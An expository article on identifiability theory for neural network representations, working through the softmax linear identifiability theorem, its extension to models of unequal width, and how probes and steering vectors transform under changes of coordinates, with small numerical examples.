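# Identifiability theory as a test of linear maps between model representations

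## What a linear map between two models might mean

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called the network's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers often find that a linear map can estimate one network's representations well from another's, even when the two networks differ in size or come from different developers. (The map multiplies by a matrix and sometimes adds a constant vector, in which case it is called affine.) Identifiability theory, a branch of statistics, studies how much of a model its outputs determine. For neural networks, it establishes which transformations of a representation leave the outputs unchanged, and under which assumptions two networks with equal outputs must have representations that differ only by such a transformation. It therefore offers a way to judge what a linear map between two networks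 is evidence for.

What these maps mean has become a practical question because they can carry tools from one model to another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between language models of different sizes within one family. They took vectors that make one of Google's Gemma-2 models answer in a given language and multiplied them by the fitted matrix. The resulting vectors had the same effect in a Gemma-2 model of another size for some languages but failed for others. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) worked across five families. They used a linear map to transfer a direction that makes one model refuse requests, and it made other models refuse too, while random directions had at most 1% of the effect.

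A linear map between two models' representations can be a mere change of coordinates, so it does not by itself show that both models hold the same variables, such as "refusal". Suppose one surveyor records positions along axes that point north and east, and another uses a slanted grid. A matrix converts every position from one notebook to the other without error, but this gives no reason to think that north is a special direction.

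### Representations and the tools that use them

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer reads from and adds to a single running vector, the residual stream. After the last layer the model has a final vector f(x) for the text x, the embedding. It also holds a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each token y that could come next. (Many authors use "embedding" for the vector that a model looks up when it first reads a token. Here it always means the final one.) The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y, a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

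p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all possible tokens y′.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that the formula also covers image classifiers, with class labels in place of a language model's tokens, and several kinds of network that learn without human labels.

Researchers use a few standard tools to study these vectors. A probe is a linear function w·h that reads a concept out of a representation h, such as whether a film review is favourable. A steering vector is a direction that one adds to a representation to change the model's behaviour. Researchers often compute it by subtracting the average representation of one set of prompts from the average of another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large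 dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches a recognisable concept.

All of them are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the papers that invoke the hypothesis use it to justify such tools without testing it.

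### Equal outputs from different coordinates

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) imagine two language models that give identical outputs on every input. The models' internal vectors may still differ, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show how.

Let a model's embedding for some text be f = (1, 2), and let the unembedding of the token "cat" be g = (3, 1). The logit for "cat" is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. We can use the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) to build a second model whose embedding is Af = (3, 2). To keep the logits the same, we multiply every unembedding by the inverse transpose of A, which has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). This changes g to (3, −2), and the logit is again 3×3 − 2×2 = 5.

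| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding of the text | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Unembedding of "cat" | (3, 1) | (3, −2) |
| Unembedding of "dog" | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Logits of "cat" and "dog" | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 |
| Probability of "cat", if these are the only tokens | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cosine between the two unembeddings | 0.32 | −0.55 |

The same holds for any invertible A, since (Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give this argument for language models in general in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They also point out that adding the same vector c to every unembedding leaves the output probabilities unchanged, because it shifts all the logits for a given text by the same amount, f·c, which the softmax cancels.

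So we cannot tell from the outputs which coordinates a model uses. Suppose the first model's first coordinate tracks whether the text is in French and its second tracks whether it is in the past tense, while the second model's first coordinate is the sum of the two. No test of the predictions would show which model keeps them separate. The outputs do not determine angles either. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" could point in loosely similar directions in the first model and away from each other in the second. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary dot products between concept directions to be meaningful, because the training objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities.

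One might object that a trained model has one definite set of weights, and that its angles are facts about it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They reply that a property which changes between weight settings with the same outputs belongs to the particular setting, and that anyone who attributes it to something more general has to show that it is stable across training runs. The objection still has some force, since initialisation and the training procedure may favour some coordinates over others. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), who want to extend identifiability theory, list initialisation and learning dynamics among the things it cannot yet explain.

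Yao and colleagues stress that probes and steering vectors also transform differently under a change of coordinates A. A steering vector v is a difference between representations, so it becomes Av. A probe w must give the same reading as before, so it becomes A⁻ᵀw. For example, if (1, 0) is both the steering vector and the probe in the first model, the steering vector in the second model might still be (1, 0) while the probe becomes (1, −1). Adding the steering vector raises the probe's reading by 1 in both models, but the cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.71. Using the same matrix to transfer both will therefore get one of them wrong, unless the matrix is a rotation or reflection.

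This argument holds at the last layer, where the logits are dot products of the representation with the unembeddings. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) covers only embeddings and unembeddings for this reason, and Lee, Canby and colleagues warn against applying results about the softmax to earlier layers. The transfer experiments mostly used layers halfway or three quarters of the way through the network, so the theory does not apply to them directly.

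### Identifiability up to a class of transformations

In classical statistics, a model is identifiable if equal outputs imply equal parameters. Neural networks don't meet this condition because, as Roeder and colleagues note, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Theorists therefore require only that the representation, rather than the parameters, be unique up to a stated class of transformations. The theory treats representations related by these transformations as equivalent, which Reizinger and colleagues compare to describing the same colours in red-green-blue or hue-saturation-value coordinates.

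Whether a representation is unique depends on what it is compared with. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two definitions that earlier work often conflated. Both start from all the parameter settings that minimise the expected loss, meaning those that perfect training on unlimited data could produce.

- Statistical identifiability up to a class H means that for any two such settings, with representations f and f′, some transformation h in H carries f′ onto f. Independent trainings agree with each other.
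- Structural identifiability up to H means that for every such setting some h in H carries f onto u, where u stands for the hidden variables that generated the data. Training finds the truth, up to h.

In both versions, the match need only hold to within a distance ε for essentially every input. Reizinger and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "relative" and "absolute" identifiability. The terminology is still unsettled, and *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) uses "identifiability" without a qualifier for the match with the ground truth.

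Exact structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If h carries f onto u and h′ carries f′ onto u, then applying h′ and then the inverse of h carries f′ onto f. The reverse does not hold. For example, a network trained on pictures of a dot at position (a, b) might learn the pair (a + b, b) in every training run. The runs agree perfectly, but none of them has a coordinate for a. The network has identified the position if H contains all invertible linear maps, but not if H contains only reorderings and changes of sign.

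The usual choices for H form a ladder, and a smaller class makes a stronger claim.

Invertible linear maps are the loosest of them. They can stretch and shear, as A does above, so lengths and angles can change, but straight lines stay straight and planes stay flat. Rigid transformations are rotations, reflections and translations, and they preserve distances and angles. (Translations are affine rather than linear, but subtracting each model's average representation removes them.) A rotation by 45 degrees takes (1, 2) to about (−0.71, 2.12), which has the same length but mixes the two coordinates. Signed permutations can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, for example taking (1, 2) to (−2, 1), so each coordinate in one model corresponds to a single coordinate in the other.

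How strong a form of identifiability one needs depends on the use. In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020) call identifiability "weak" if it holds up to a linear map plus a constant, and "strong" if it holds up to a permutation and a separate scale and offset for each coordinate. They think the weak form may be enough for classification, because the class boundaries move with the representation. As a counterexample, they give a causal discovery method that tests whether individual hidden variables are independent of the observations. If the representation is off by a rotation, the method fails because it tests mixtures of the hidden variables.

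How closely two real models match can depend on which class of maps is allowed. Nelson and colleagues compared two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, from separate training runs, and measured the average mismatch between their representations as a share of the diameter of the representation space. The mismatch was 0.219 under the best permutation, 0.150 under the best rigid transformation (with rescaling allowed) and 0.131 under the best linear map. Some improvement was expected because each class contains the one before it, but most of it came between permutations and rigid transformations. This suggests that the two copies have much the same geometry, oriented along different axes.

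### What a map could be evidence for

People who report a good linear map between two models may mean that the models compute the same outputs, that they share a linear space, or that they share individual variables that exist in the world. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

Two models can have linearly related embeddings and still give different outputs, so equal outputs have to be shown by comparing the outputs themselves. If we swap the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" in the first model of the table, the embeddings don't change. The identity matrix therefore maps the original model's embeddings perfectly onto the new model's, yet the probability of "cat" falls from 0.73 to 0.27. Conversely, Roeder and colleagues proved that equal predictions force a linear relation between the embeddings if the vectors are varied enough. Where that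 theorem applies, a linear map between final layers follows from the equal predictions and is not a separate discovery.

To show that two models share a linear space, a map must also predict the representations of inputs that were not used to fit it. Tools transferred between the models add some evidence if control directions fail where the transferred direction works, as they did in the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues. They take the transfer of the refusal direction as evidence that the refusal mechanism corresponds in the two models. Chen and colleagues interpret their own results as support for a weak form of "universality", the view that good models learn the same features. These interpretations seem fair for the directions and kinds of text they tested. The results do not show that the whole spaces match, because two representations can agree on one distribution of inputs and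 differ elsewhere, as Yao and colleagues point out.

The claim about variables in the world is the hardest to support. No comparison between two models can settle it, because both could have learned the same mixture of variables, like the networks that learn (a + b, b). Supporting it requires either assumptions about how the data arose or data whose hidden variables the experimenter already knows. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different networks converge on one shared representation, can cause confusion on this point. Reizinger and colleagues observe that it concerns the similarity of two learned representations, whereas most identifiability theorems relate a learned representation to the process that generated the data.

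Even when the variables are known, it is easy to pick the wrong ones. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe a small transformer that other researchers trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A linear map between two such networks could fit perfectly without showing which description of the board to look for.

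## Why equal predictions force a linear relation

We can apply any invertible matrix to a model's embeddings without changing its outputs if we adjust the unembeddings to compensate. The linear identifiability theorem is the converse. Under certain conditions, the embeddings and unembeddings of two models with identical outputs can differ only by such a change, apart from a constant vector added to all the unembeddings.

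Take two models with embeddings f and f′ and unembeddings g and g′. Both use vectors with m coordinates, and both choose among the same outputs. Pick one output y₀ as a reference point, the pivot, and write g₀(y) for the difference g(y) − g(y₀). The first model satisfies the diversity condition if its embeddings f(x) span the whole m-dimensional space and its differences g₀(y) span it too. (Vectors span a space if weighted sums of them reach every point in it.) The theorem states that if p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every input x and every output y, then there is an invertible matrix A such that

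f(x) = A f′(x) and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y), for every x and y.

The 2020 proof by Roeder and colleagues requires diversity of both models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that requires it of only one, which the proof below follows.

### The models it covers

The theorem applies to any model with the softmax form given earlier. Roeder and colleagues showed that these include several well-known kinds.

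- Next-token predictors such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.
- Fill-in models such as BERT, which learn to restore words removed from a text. BERT predicts each missing word separately, so its probability for several of them together is only approximate.
- Classifiers, where g(y) is the label's column in the last weight matrix.
- Contrastive learners, which learn to pick a true match out of a set of distractors. In contrastive predictive coding (CPC), the model sees one part of an image and has to recognise another patch of the same image among patches from other images.

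Some models also add a fixed bias to each output's score. These models still fit the formula if we append a 1 to every embedding and each output's bias to its unembedding. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, is not in this family because it applies a nonlinear function to the score.

### The proof

1. *Remove the normaliser.* The softmax divides every exp(f(x)·g(y)) by the same sum, which depends on x but not on y. The sum therefore cancels when we divide the probability of y by that of the pivot: log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·g(y) − f(x)·g(y₀) = f(x)·g₀(y).
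2. *Equate the models.* Their probabilities are equal, so these log ratios are equal as well: f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for every x and y.
3. *Stack m equations.* The diversity condition guarantees m outputs whose differences g₀(y) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Let L be the matrix that has these differences as its columns, and let L′ hold the second model's differences for the same outputs. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
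4. *Invert.* The columns of L are independent, so L has an inverse and f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x). This gives A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ. The input x does not appear in A, so one matrix works for every input, and we can compute it from the unembeddings alone.
5. *Check that A is invertible.* A matrix that flattened the space could not produce vectors that span all m dimensions. But A produces the first model's embeddings, which do span them.
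6. *Relate the unembeddings.* Putting f(x) = A f′(x) into step 2 gives f′(x)·(Aᵀg₀(y) − g₀′(y)) = 0 for every x. The embeddings f′(x) span the space, since they equal A⁻¹f(x), and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. Hence g₀′(y) = Aᵀg₀(y), which is the second equation of the theorem.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proves that the matrix is the same for any valid choice of pivot and m other outputs. Each choice gives a matrix that maps f′(x) to f(x) for every x, and because the vectors f′(x) span the space, only one matrix can do this.

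Khemakhem and colleagues proved a closely related theorem at about the same time, for models that assign a probability to x given y. The normaliser in those models depends on y, so it does not cancel in step 1, which leaves a constant for each output. The embeddings therefore agree only up to a matrix and a constant vector, f(x) = A f′(x) + c. The theorem requires f to be differentiable with a Jacobian (the matrix of its partial derivatives) of full rank, instead of requiring embeddings that span the space. That condition makes sense for pixels, which vary continuously, but not for text.

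### An example with three outputs

We can give the "cat" and "dog" models from earlier a third token, "fish". We also add (1, 1) to all of the second model's unembeddings, which should not change its predictions.

| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unembedding of "cat" | (3, 1) | (4, −1) |
| Unembedding of "dog" | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Unembedding of "fish" | (−4, 3) | (−3, 8) |
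| "cat" minus "dog" | (3, −1) | (3, −4) |
| "fish" minus "dog" | (−4, 1) | (−4, 5) |

Suppose we know only this table and the fact that the two models always make the same predictions. Let the embedding of some text be (a, b) in the first model and (s, t) in the second. With "dog" as the pivot, step 2 gives two equations:

3a − b = 3s − 4t

−4a + b = −4s + 5t

Adding the two equations gives a = s − t, and substituting this into either one gives b = t. So A has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). This is the inverse of the matrix we used to build the second model from the first, and we recovered it without using any embeddings.

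The text from the earlier example has the embedding (3, 2) in the second model, and A correctly maps it to (1, 2). The logits of "cat", "dog" and "fish" are 5, 4 and 2 in the first model and 10, 9 and 7 in the second. The added vector raises each logit by 5, so both models give the probabilities 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

### What fails without each assumption

The predictions must agree exactly, even on outputs to which both models give very low probability. If one model gives "fish" a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, no user would notice, but the log ratio in step 1 differs by almost 7. Equal accuracy or equal average loss is a much weaker condition. The predictions must also agree on every input to which we want to apply the map. Step 4 treats each input separately, so two models that agree on English text but not on French are guaranteed a linear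 relation only on English. Separately trained models almost never agree exactly, and whether near agreement is enough depends on how we measure the difference between their predictions.

The diversity condition rules out directions in which an embedding can change without affecting the predictions. If we remove "fish" from the example, the only difference left is (3, −1), and adding a multiple of (1, 3) to an embedding does not change its dot product with that vector. The embedding (1, 2) could become (2, 5), and the logit of "cat" would still exceed that of "dog" by 1. A model could add a different multiple for every text, such as the square of the text's length. Its predictions would match the original model's, but in general no matrix could turn one set of embeddings into the other.

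The embeddings also need to vary. Suppose all the first model's embeddings lay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). We could then change the unembedding of "cat" from (3, 1) to (5, 0) without affecting any logit, so the predictions would no longer determine the unembeddings. The matrix A might also not be invertible, in which case a linear map could exist in only one direction. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) showed in *All or None* that without diversity, only the parts of the vectors that contribute to the logits have to be linearly related.

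Diversity requires more outputs than dimensions, because m independent differences need m outputs and a pivot. Language models easily meet this requirement: GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its embeddings have between 768 and 1,600 coordinates depending on the version. Image classifiers often have too few outputs. With ten classes and 512 coordinates, there are at most nine independent differences, so the embeddings can vary in at least 503 dimensions without affecting the predictions. Roeder and colleagues were mainly interested in pretraining, and they call it "an interesting curiosity" that the theorem also covers supervised classifiers.

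Having many outputs does not guarantee that enough of the differences are independent. Roeder and colleagues consider independence a mild assumption, since randomly initialised weights are exactly dependent with probability zero. Near-dependence seems a more realistic worry. If one column of the matrix L is almost a weighted sum of the others, inverting L magnifies small discrepancies, which is harmless when the predictions are exactly equal but not when they are only close. Roeder and colleagues discuss such matrices in the published version of their paper and suggest choosing different outputs, but this would not help if all the unembeddings barely varied in some direction.

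Both models must also have the same set of possible outputs and the same width. Language models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens, so the theorem does not apply directly to comparisons across model families. The widths must match because we could append a zero to every embedding in the example and an arbitrary number to every unembedding without changing the predictions, but no invertible matrix maps two coordinates to three. Marconato and colleagues extended the theorem to unequal widths. Everything before the final layer can differ, including the number of layers and the architecture.

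The theorem covers only the final-layer representation f(x), the vector that enters the last matrix multiplication. Earlier layers reach the logits through nonlinear operations, so there is no linear system to invert. In GPT-2, f(x) comes after a final normalisation step, so the theorem doesn't cover even the residual stream just before that step. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

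### What this means for a map that someone has found

The theorem guarantees a linear map between models that meet its conditions, so finding such a map is not evidence that either model has learned meaningful variables.

If we give every text and every token its own random list of m numbers, a softmax can turn their dot products into predictions. We can then train a second model of width m to reproduce those predictions exactly. With enough texts and tokens, its embeddings will be a linear function of the random lists, even though the lists mean nothing. The theorem is essentially about factoring a table of log ratios, which has a row for each text and a column for each token. Each model's embeddings factor this table into two narrower ones, and such a factorisation is unique up to an invertible matrix.

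Real models never make exactly equal predictions, so finding a good linear map between their representations is partly a discovery. The theorem does not guarantee such a map, and its existence needs an explanation. The predictions may be close in the relevant sense, or training may tend to produce similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* mentions the early phases of training as a possible cause of similarity that its own bounds cannot explain. Neither explanation implies that the shared coordinates correspond to anything in the world.

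The theorem also specifies which linear map should relate the embeddings, which makes it more useful as a test. We can fit a matrix B on pairs of embeddings of the same texts, compute A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ from the unembeddings, and compare the two. If the models' predictions are equal and the texts are varied enough to determine B, then A and B must be identical.

Comparing the fitted map B with the matrix computed from the unembeddings can expose a misleading fit, such as the perfect one between the first model and its copy with the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" swapped. In this case B is the identity. With "fish" included, the matrix computed from the unembeddings has rows (10, −3) and (33, −10) and sends (1, 2) to (4, 13). The two maps differ because the models' predictions differ. Mean CCA, a common score for linear similarity, would not detect this. It equals 1 for the embeddings because they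 are identical. It also equals 1 for the unembeddings, because any rearrangement of three points in a plane that are not on one line is a linear map plus a constant.

A language model has many more outputs than the m + 1 needed to compute A, so A can be computed from many different sets of them. If two models make the same predictions, every set gives the same matrix, so any disagreement between the matrices shows that the predictions differ. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* uses this to measure dissimilarity, by averaging the squared distance between f(x) and A f′(x) over inputs and over every choice of pivot and m other outputs. Under a slightly stronger version of the diversity condition, this average is zero exactly when the two models make the same predictions. Passing these tests would not show that the variables are meaningful, since the models built from random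 numbers would pass them too.

### How closely trained models follow the theorem

Roeder and colleagues also examined how close real training comes to the theorem's ideal case. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of each model's coordinates so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further pairs. Mean CCA is the average of these correlations. Noisy dimensions can produce high correlations by chance, so for some comparisons they first reduced each representation to its directions of greatest variance, a variant called SVCCA.

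Their most controlled experiment met all the conditions by design. The inputs were random points in a plane, divided by angle into 18 classes, and the embeddings had two coordinates. The labels came from an initial network trained on these classes, so a network of the same design could in principle reproduce them perfectly. Two new networks, trained from different random starting points, reached the maximum mean CCA after about 4,000 training steps.

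They then trained pairs of CPC models with 64-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each model received a patch from the top half of a picture and had to identify the matching patch from the bottom half. Mean CCA rose during training. It was also higher for models trained on more data and for larger models (sizes ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units). One would expect this if better-trained models approach the same predictions, but the experiment did not measure how similar the predictions were.

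The final comparison used the four public sizes of GPT-2 and about 2,000 sentences. For every pair of models, Roeder and colleagues computed SVCCA at the last layer and at three earlier ones, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 directions. The last layers correlated much more strongly than the earlier ones and, according to the published version, "approach a mean correlation coefficient of 1.0".

They call this strong evidence of linear identifiability, but the four models have different widths and make different predictions, so the theorem does not guarantee a linear relation between them. The theorem also does not cover earlier layers, so it does not predict that they should be less similar. The correlations show only that some linear map fits well, not that it is the one implied by the unembeddings. The result is better seen as a sign that the final layers of related language models can be close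 to linearly related even where the theorem does not strictly apply.

Later measurements on image classifiers found less linear similarity. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-10, using two-dimensional embeddings so that ten classes would be enough for the theorem to apply. Two of the runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55. Images of each class formed a cluster in both runs, but in a different order, with trucks between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. This is consistent with the theorem because the runs' predictions differed considerably despite the similar losses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was about 1.1, whereas identical predictions would give 0.

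Training one model to imitate another does not necessarily solve the problem. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* reports an experiment in which "student" networks learned from a "teacher" on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Students trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's predictions reached a mean CCA of 0.52 with the teacher. Students trained to match its logits reached about 0.77, although their accuracy was only about one percentage point higher.

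## Models of different width and the properties they share

The equal-width theorem does not apply when comparing the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 and 1,600 coordinates. Marconato and colleagues dropped both the equal-width requirement and the diversity condition. Under these weaker assumptions, equal predictions determine only the part of an embedding that affects the logits, up to a linear map, and the rest can be almost anything.

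### The part of a vector that affects the logits

A model's probabilities depend only on the dot products f(x)·g₀(y), where g₀(y) is the unembedding of y minus that of the pivot. Let F be the subspace spanned by the embeddings f(x), and G the subspace spanned by the differences g₀(y). Any component of an embedding that is perpendicular to G adds nothing to these dot products, and neither does any component of a difference that is perpendicular to F.

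To isolate what remains, project G perpendicularly onto F and call the result M. Then project F onto G and call the result N. Writing P for the projection onto a subspace, we have

f(x)·g₀(y) = (P_M f(x))·(P_N g₀(y)).

M and N always have the same number of dimensions. Marconato and colleagues call this number the effective complexity of the model. For example, if the embeddings fill the floor of a room and the differences fill a vertical plane, M and N are both the line where the plane meets the floor, and the effective complexity is 1. If the plane slopes at 45 degrees instead, its projection covers the whole floor, so M is the floor, N is the sloping plane, and the effective complexity is 2.

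Effective complexity depends only on a model's predictions, because it equals the rank of the table of log ratios, and two models with the same predictions have the same table.

### Extended linear equivalence

Let the two models have widths d and d′. They are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity k and there are two matrices R and S of rank k, with d rows and d′ columns, such that

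P_M f(x) = R P_M′ f′(x) and P_N g₀(y) = S P_N′ g₀′(y), for every x and y, with RᵀS = P_M′ P_N′.

R maps M′ invertibly to M, and S maps N′ invertibly to N. The condition on RᵀS keeps the dot products equal, as the pairing of A with A⁻ᵀ did before. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models make the same predictions if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent. Their proof starts from the same pivot step as the proof of the equal-width theorem, but uses pseudo-inverses where the matrices have no inverse. If the widths are equal and one model is diverse, each of the four subspaces is the whole space, and the result reduces to the equal-width theorem.

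Two diverse models of different widths cannot make exactly the same predictions, because a diverse model of width m has effective complexity m. If the largest GPT-2 reproduced the smallest one's predictions, at least 832 of its 1,600 dimensions would contribute nothing to the logits.

In principle, training could produce equivalent models of different widths, because two models make the same predictions if both can represent the true distribution of text and both reach the best possible loss. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happens. A fixed width limits which distributions a model can represent, and the softmax gives every sequence a positive probability, while some sequences never occur in real text. They also hypothesize that a similar result holds for models with different vocabularies, restricted to the shared tokens.

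### A narrow and a wide model with the same predictions

We can build a wide model from the two-coordinate "cat", "dog" and "fish" model by replacing each embedding (a, b) with (a + b, b, a²).

| | Narrow model | Wide model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unembedding of "cat" | (3, 1) | (3, −2, 1) |
| Unembedding of "dog" | (0, 2) | (0, 2, 1) |
| Unembedding of "fish" | (−4, 3) | (−4, 7, 1) |
| Embedding of text 1 | (1, 2) | (3, 2, 1) |
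| Embedding of text 2 | (2, 4) | (6, 4, 4) |
| Embedding of text 3 | (3, 6) | (9, 6, 9) |
| Logits for text 1 | 5, 4, 2 | 6, 5, 3 |
| Logits for text 2 | 10, 8, 4 | 14, 12, 8 |
| Logits for text 3 | 15, 12, 6 | 24, 21, 15 |

Every unembedding in the wide model ends in 1, so the third coordinate of a text's embedding adds the same amount (1, 4 or 9) to all the logits for that text, and the softmax cancels it. Both models have effective complexity 2. In the wide model, M and N are both the plane of the first two coordinates. The first two coordinates of its embeddings are a linear function of the narrow model's embeddings, which maps (a, b) to (a + b, b).

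No linear map produces the third coordinate from the narrow embedding. The narrow embedding of text 2 lies halfway between those of texts 1 and 3, so any linear map, with or without an added constant, would put the third coordinate of text 2 at 5, halfway between 1 and 9, but the true value is 4. A linear map does exist from the wide embedding to the narrow one, since it can ignore the third coordinate. But if another wide model stored the length of the text there instead of a², no linear map would relate the two wide models in either direction. Marconato and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a cosine wave distorts a coordinate that the logits ignore.

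Two models can therefore compute the same thing even if the linear fit between their whole representations is poor, because the ignored coordinates can dominate the error of the fit if they vary a lot.

### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Marconato and colleagues ask whether a concept that a linear probe finds in one model must also be in every model that makes the same predictions. To answer this, they define linear properties by a model's answers to questions, which avoids any assumption about hidden variables behind the text.

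Take a text s, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and append the query q, "Is the text written in English?" The model then gives probabilities to the replies "yes" and "no". Let Γ be a subspace that contains the relevant difference between unembeddings, here the line through g(yes) − g(no). The model linearly represents q on Γ if there are a matrix T and a vector t such that, for every text s,

P_Γ f(s followed by q) = P_Γ (T f(s) + t).

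This property is called relational linearity. Taking the dot product of both sides with g(yes) − g(no) makes it easier to interpret:

log [p(yes | s, q) / p(no | s, q)] = w·f(s) + b, with w = Tᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)) and b = t·(g(yes) − g(no)).

So a linear probe on the text alone recovers the answer the model would give if asked, even if that answer is wrong.

Models of equal width that satisfy the diversity condition share the property if their predictions are equal. Both models then have the same log ratio of "yes" to "no", and f = A f′. If the log ratio is w·f(s) + b, it is also w·A f′(s) + b = (Aᵀw)·f′(s) + b, which is a linear probe on the other model. The argument also works in reverse, so either all such models with these predictions have the property or none do.

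Without diversity, the result requires that Γ lie inside N and that the directions from which the answer is read (the line through w in the example) lie inside M. Then every model with the same predictions linearly represents the query on a subspace that corresponds to Γ.

The wide model shows why the second condition matters. Suppose its third coordinate were 1 for English texts and 0 for all others, and it answered the question accordingly. A probe on that coordinate would identify English texts perfectly. Another model could store 0 there for every text and still answer the question in the same way, because a network computes the embedding of the text with the question separately from the embedding of the text alone. A linear probe on that model's embedding of the text could detect the language only if the first two coordinates also encoded it.

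In the same framework, Marconato and colleagues define steering as finding a vector v that changes the reading for one query but not for others, such as whether the text is in Italian or contains a plus sign. For yes-or-no queries, v must satisfy w₀·v ≠ 0 for the target query's probe w₀ and w·v = 0 for every other probe w. Such a vector exists whenever w₀ is not a weighted sum of the other probes. This result concerns the linear formula. In a transformer, however, the final vector for a text is not an input to the computation for a longer text, so adding v to it would not by itself change the model's answer to a question asked afterwards.

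The difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is often nearly parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues proved that two such differences are parallel within N exactly when the log ratios of the two word pairs are proportional after every text. These ratios depend only on the predictions, so all equivalent models share this property, but only within N. For example, if no embedding varies along the third coordinate, the differences (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 7) have proportional effects on the logits without being parallel.

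Real models seem more regular than this theorem requires. Researchers often see parallel differences after principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Large distortions outside M and N would dominate the variance and hide this pattern, so Marconato and colleagues infer that any distortions are probably small. They suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold, or that the architecture and training algorithm may make some equivalent models more likely than others.

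The all-or-none result also doesn't explain why a linear property arises at all. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses that question by making assumptions about the hidden variables that generate text. Marconato and colleagues need no such assumptions, but their theorem would apply equally to parallel differences between meaningless strings of letters.

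### How steering vectors and probes transform

When f = A f′ for an invertible A, a steering vector v′ becomes A v′, and a probe w′ becomes w = A⁻ᵀw′. The probe's rule follows from f′ = A⁻¹f, since w′·A⁻¹f(x) = (A⁻ᵀw′)·f(x). If the map also adds a constant vector c, then c cancels in the steering vector, which is a difference between two representations, but the probe's constant must change from b′ to b′ − w·c.

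For example, let the steering vector and the probe both be (1, 1) in the original model.

| Matrix A | Steering vector A v′ | Probe A⁻ᵀw′ | Cosine between them | Dot product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| The same rotation, tripled | (−3, 3) | (−1/3, 1/3) | 1 | 2 |
| First coordinate multiplied by 10 | (10, 1) | (0.1, 1) | 0.20 | 2 |

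The dot product never changes, because it is the amount by which adding the steering vector raises the probe's reading. The probe and steering vector point in the same direction only under the rotations. Confusing the two rules can cause large errors. In the last row, the original representation (1, −1) becomes (10, −1), and the correct probe still reads 0. Multiplying the probe by A, as though it were a steering vector, would give (10, 1), which reads 99.

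The vectors A v and A⁻ᵀv are parallel for every v exactly when A is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform rescaling. This is because they are parallel only if AᵀA v is parallel to v, which holds for every v only if AᵀA is a multiple of the identity. Rescaling still changes the lengths of the two vectors in opposite ways, as the third row of the table shows.

Yao and colleagues prove more generally that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into steering vectors that is consistent under all invertible changes of coordinates is the one that sends every probe to zero. They point to interpretability studies that nevertheless add probe weights to activations or compare them with steering vectors by cosine. Adding probe weights may still work in a particular model, but it relies on that model's ordinary dot product, and an equivalent model could give a different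 result.
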